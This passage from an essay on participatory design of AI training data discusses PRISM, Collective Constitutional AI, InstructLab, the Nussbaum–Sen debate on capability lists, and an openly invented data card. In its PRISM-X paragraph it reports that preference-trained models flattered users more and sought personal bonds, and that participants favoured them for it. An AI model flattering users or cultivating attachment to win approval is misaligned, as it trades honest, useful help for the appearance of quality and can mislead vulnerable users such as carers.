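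PRISM collected ratings instead. Its researchers paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models about subjects they chose themselves, with some prompting towards values and controversial topics. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. For example, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, Americans on average seemed no worse off than with a representative 100, but non-white Americans were worse off.

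For *PRISM-X*, 530 of the participants came back two years later and compared four models without knowing which was which. They chose the original Llama model's opening answer 22.0% of the time, that of a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings 28.5% of the time, and that of a version that also adapted to each person's own ratings 31.8% of the time. Participants liked the trained versions more, but those versions also wrote longer answers, flattered users a little more and tried harder to form a personal bond, and participants favoured all three. A carer might well prefer a reply that praises her appeal over one that points out its weakest argument.

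People can also choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. On average, only 15% of the four-answer sets from a single model included a traditional answer. When the researchers told a model to write four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%. Models trained on these more varied sets beat the original at expressing a chosen value in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, up from about half. A language model judged the comparisons, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people liked the result.

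Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The lesson also applies to appeals, because a carer choosing among four equally meek drafts cannot show that she wanted a firmer one.

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, let the public write rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the team scored each statement s by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed:

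score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The product is low if either group objects. The team trained a model on the statements that scored about 0.72 or higher and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's statements showed less social bias in all nine areas tested and did equally well on general knowledge and maths. The public had asked for answers that suit people with disabilities, a need Anthropic's list didn't specifically mention, and the drop in disability bias was comparatively large. Of these projects, this one comes closest to showing that a need the public added changed a model, although it compared only one model of each kind.

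*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if the software detects it as a group, and carers are probably spread across both of the groups it detects. Suppose carers are 15% of each group and all agree that the assistant should recognise when someone is looking after a relative. If 40% of everyone else agrees and the rest pass, the statement gets 49% agreement in each group and a score of 0.24, so it fails even though nobody voted against it.

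The researchers also made many decisions themselves. They supplied 21 starter statements, cut 1,127 submissions to 275, merged similar ones and set the cut-off. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. They also removed proposals that a list of principles couldn't put into effect, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. They would probably have removed a request for better training data on benefits too. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, so the public influenced how the assistant answered but not which kinds of request it was trained on. *C3AI* (2025) says that nobody had yet tested how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

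Only InstructLab let outsiders propose the categories themselves. This open-source project applied the *LAB* method to IBM's Granite models, and anyone could submit a new task with a few examples. Volunteers and staff reviewed each proposal. According to *Triaging contributions*, one team checked that it was relevant and complete, and another approved it. A carers' charity could have proposed adding "benefits appeals" to the list directly, if it had someone who could use GitHub. The project archived its taxonomy in September 2025, so nobody can add to it there any more. The benchmark scores in *LAB* measure the method as a whole and don't show what public contributions achieved.

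### A fixed list or a public argument

Nussbaum and Sen disagreed about a similar problem. Both judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argued that this idea is too vague to guide anyone without saying which capabilities matter most. Some freedoms are trivial, and some, such as a rich person's freedom to pollute, harm others. Asking people what they want isn't enough, because people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. She defended a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's political and material environment.

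Sen replied in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that he objected to "one predetermined canonical list" that theorists draw up without public discussion, not to lists in general. He thought the right list depends on its purpose and the circumstances. In his example, it made sense to concentrate on things like elementary education and basic health when India became independent in 1947, but the internet later made access to communication much more important.

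A developer who followed Nussbaum would start with needs that any general assistant has to meet, however rarely they appear in its logs. Political speech and association are on her list, so help with a protest leaflet would be guaranteed a minimum amount of training data. Care would fall under health, emotions and affiliation. But her ten headings are far too broad to sort training data, and somebody would still have to decide how "bodily health" applies to a question about sedatives. Nussbaum expected the list to need more detail and left that to each society.

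On Sen's view, a coding tool and a general assistant should have different lists. The people affected should help settle each list through public discussion, and the developer should reopen it when circumstances change. Sen would probably ask why No Robots took its shares from a description of OpenAI's early customers. But public discussion takes time that carers and people with two jobs don't have, and a developer could hold discussions for years without changing anything.

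Sen's approach suits task categories better, because assistants have different purposes and the categories go out of date quickly. Nussbaum's list is still useful as a check on the outcome. If a public process produces a scheme with nothing on care or political association, the organisers should find out who was missing before concluding that nobody needs help with either.

### Monitoring, replacement and token consultation

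Naming a need can expose the people who have it, as the Iowa nurses feared. A label for union organising could do real damage if a developer applied it to live conversations. The developer can instead label commissioned and generated prompts, train and test on those, and leave its users' chats unlabelled. It would then need surveys to learn about demand, but people may prefer being asked. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation methods that ask chatbot users directly at 74 out of 100, and of methods that infer things about them at 53.

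Carers may also not want a machine to do their work. WorkBank covered only handing tasks over, so a scheme should separate helping someone with a task from doing it for them. A daughter might like advice on how to tell her father he has to stop driving, but be appalled at the idea of an assistant telling him. A better assistant could still give a council an excuse to cut home visits. No category scheme can prevent that, which is a reason to ask carers' organisations whether they want the category at all.

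Participation can also be token. The PRISM researchers called their own version "thin" because the people whose ratings improve a model don't usually share in the profits. A reasonable test is whether participants changed something the developer wouldn't have changed on its own. Wolof speakers changed the Aya dataset but not the model. A developer should say which decisions are open before it consults anyone, and afterwards it should publish the proposals it rejected, with its reasons. It should also pay participants, since unpaid consultation favours those with time to spare.

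### A record to publish with the data

Singh and colleagues published a data card with Aya, a short document describing the dataset. A similar page about the category scheme would let outsiders see many of the judgments behind it without reading the data. Here is one for the dataset in the worked example, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | General assistant for adults in the UK |
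| Authors of the scheme | Five staff researchers wrote the first draft. A paid panel of 24 carers, care aides, cleaners and union organisers revised it. |
| Who had the final say | The head of training data, who accepted 9 of the panel's 14 proposals. The other five appear in an appendix with reasons. |
| Sources | 92,000 prompts from public datasets. For the new categories: 1,200 from public chat logs, 4,800 from a language model using seed requests and official guidance, and 2,000 from carers and workers. |
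| Shares of examples | Maths 27.6%, coding 15.1%, general chat 12.4%, safety 11.8%, knowledge recall 11.2%, multilingual 10.6%, precise instructions 3.2%. Unpaid care, public offices, problems at work, and protest and organising 2% each. |
| Shares of text | Maths 41%, coding 22%, the four new categories 5% together, everything else 32% |
| Overlap rule | Requests about care count as care, whatever else they involve |
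| Exclusions | Filters removed 3,100 prompts, including 410 about medicines. Staff read 200 of those 410 and restored 65. |
| Tests | 460 prompts for each new category. No release if a pass rate falls by more than five points. |
| Known gaps | The new categories are in English only. No contributor was over 75. Nobody has tested advice for live-in workers. |
| Next review | In twelve months, or sooner if a panel member asks |
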